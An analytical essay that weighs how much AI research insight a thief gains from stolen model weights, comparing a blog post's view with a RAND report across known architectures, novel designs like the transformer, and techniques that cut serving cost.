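In the short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that thieves would learn little about AI research from stolen weights, which reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for models that have absorbed a company's secrets, for example by training on its internal documents, because a thief could ask the model about those secrets. He also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

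A reader replied that current models are unlikely to know how their developers trained them. The reader also thought that the architecture might contain useful insights, especially in a pickle file, and that the weights might reveal some of the training data. A pickle file can contain more than tensors, but most of what it could add is settings.

The RAND report treats insights as more important, because a rival with enough compute, data and skill can use them in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into those used during training, after training and when running the model. Architecture belongs to the first group, along with training algorithms, scaling laws and data selection methods.

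Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. But the method changes the values of the weights and leaves no recognizable tensor in the finished model. Their other example, DeepSeek's ability to compete with much less compute, depends partly on distillation, which a header doesn't show either.

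The two positions are compatible. RAND claims only that weights can reveal some innovations, and Banerjee agrees that they reveal the architecture. RAND and Banerjee differ in emphasis, and which emphasis is right depends on what the thief finds in the weights.

### A known design

Suppose a thief stole the weights of a closed flagship model and found that it used latent attention, a sparse indexer and several hundred experts per layer. Published models with working code already use all three. The thief could apply this knowledge to their next model, as RAND says, but a rival could have taken the same designs from public papers.

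The thief would still learn which published options a leading developer had chosen, probably based on expensive private tests. That has some value, because developers often take months to adopt a published technique, perhaps partly because they don't know whether it works at scale.

### A new design

A thief who had found a transformer in 2016 would have gained far more. By the estimates above, the design was worth about 77× at the compute budgets of 2017 and perhaps several hundred times at those of 2023. It was also simple, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use its attention mechanism as an example of an insight small enough to leak in a casual conversation. Banerjee's "not much else" would be technically correct in this case but misleading, because the architecture alone would have been a major secret.

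RAND's condition that the thief needs compute, data and skill also matters more in this case. At the smallest scale Gundlach's team compared, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only 7.9×, and it grew with every increase in compute. A large developer would therefore gain much more than a small one from the same stolen design. The thief would also have to learn how to train the model. Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with the SGD optimizer and batches of more than 128 sequences, and a deployed weight file doesn't record the optimizer.

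The thief's one advantage over a researcher who read about the idea would be evidence that the design works at full scale, because the thief would have a finished model that performs well. Small experiments might not show this.

The chance of such a find today is very uncertain. Gundlach's accounting contains only one architectural change of this size in eleven years, which is too few to estimate a rate. Even then, a discovery would keep its value only until someone else made or published it. RAND calls this period an insight's shelf life and says it can range from weeks to years.

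### A design that cuts serving cost

Techniques that shrink the KV cache hardly appear in measures of training efficiency. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives multi-query attention a training gain of 1×, meaning none, compared with 10× to 50× for the transformer at large scale. Patel and Han also note that their method does not count gains from grouped-query attention. A thief who found a new technique of this kind would have gained nothing by the compute measure.

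Measured by cost, the gain could be large. Kimi K3, for example, cuts its cache roughly fourfold by mixing attention types. RAND counts methods that make models cheaper to run as insights, and these methods are usually clearly visible in the tensors. Banerjee's view seems weakest here, because the architecture would contain most of what a rival needed to know. The rival would benefit in proportion to how much text its models generate, so the knowledge would be worth more to a company with millions of users than to a small laboratory.

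Cheaper generation can also lead to better models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a very large number of answers during training, so a developer that halves the cost of each answer can generate twice as many on the same budget. A lead in serving cost may therefore become a lead in capability over time, an effect that pretraining experiments don't measure.

A developer can also lower the cost of an answer without changing the architecture. The cost is roughly the number of tokens times the cost of each token, and Moonshot cut the number of reasoning tokens by about 30% with the same architecture. Public designs are also improving quickly. DeepSeek V4, for example, reduced the cache tenfold. A closed developer would have to keep finding savings of that size to hold a long-term cost advantage from its attention design alone.
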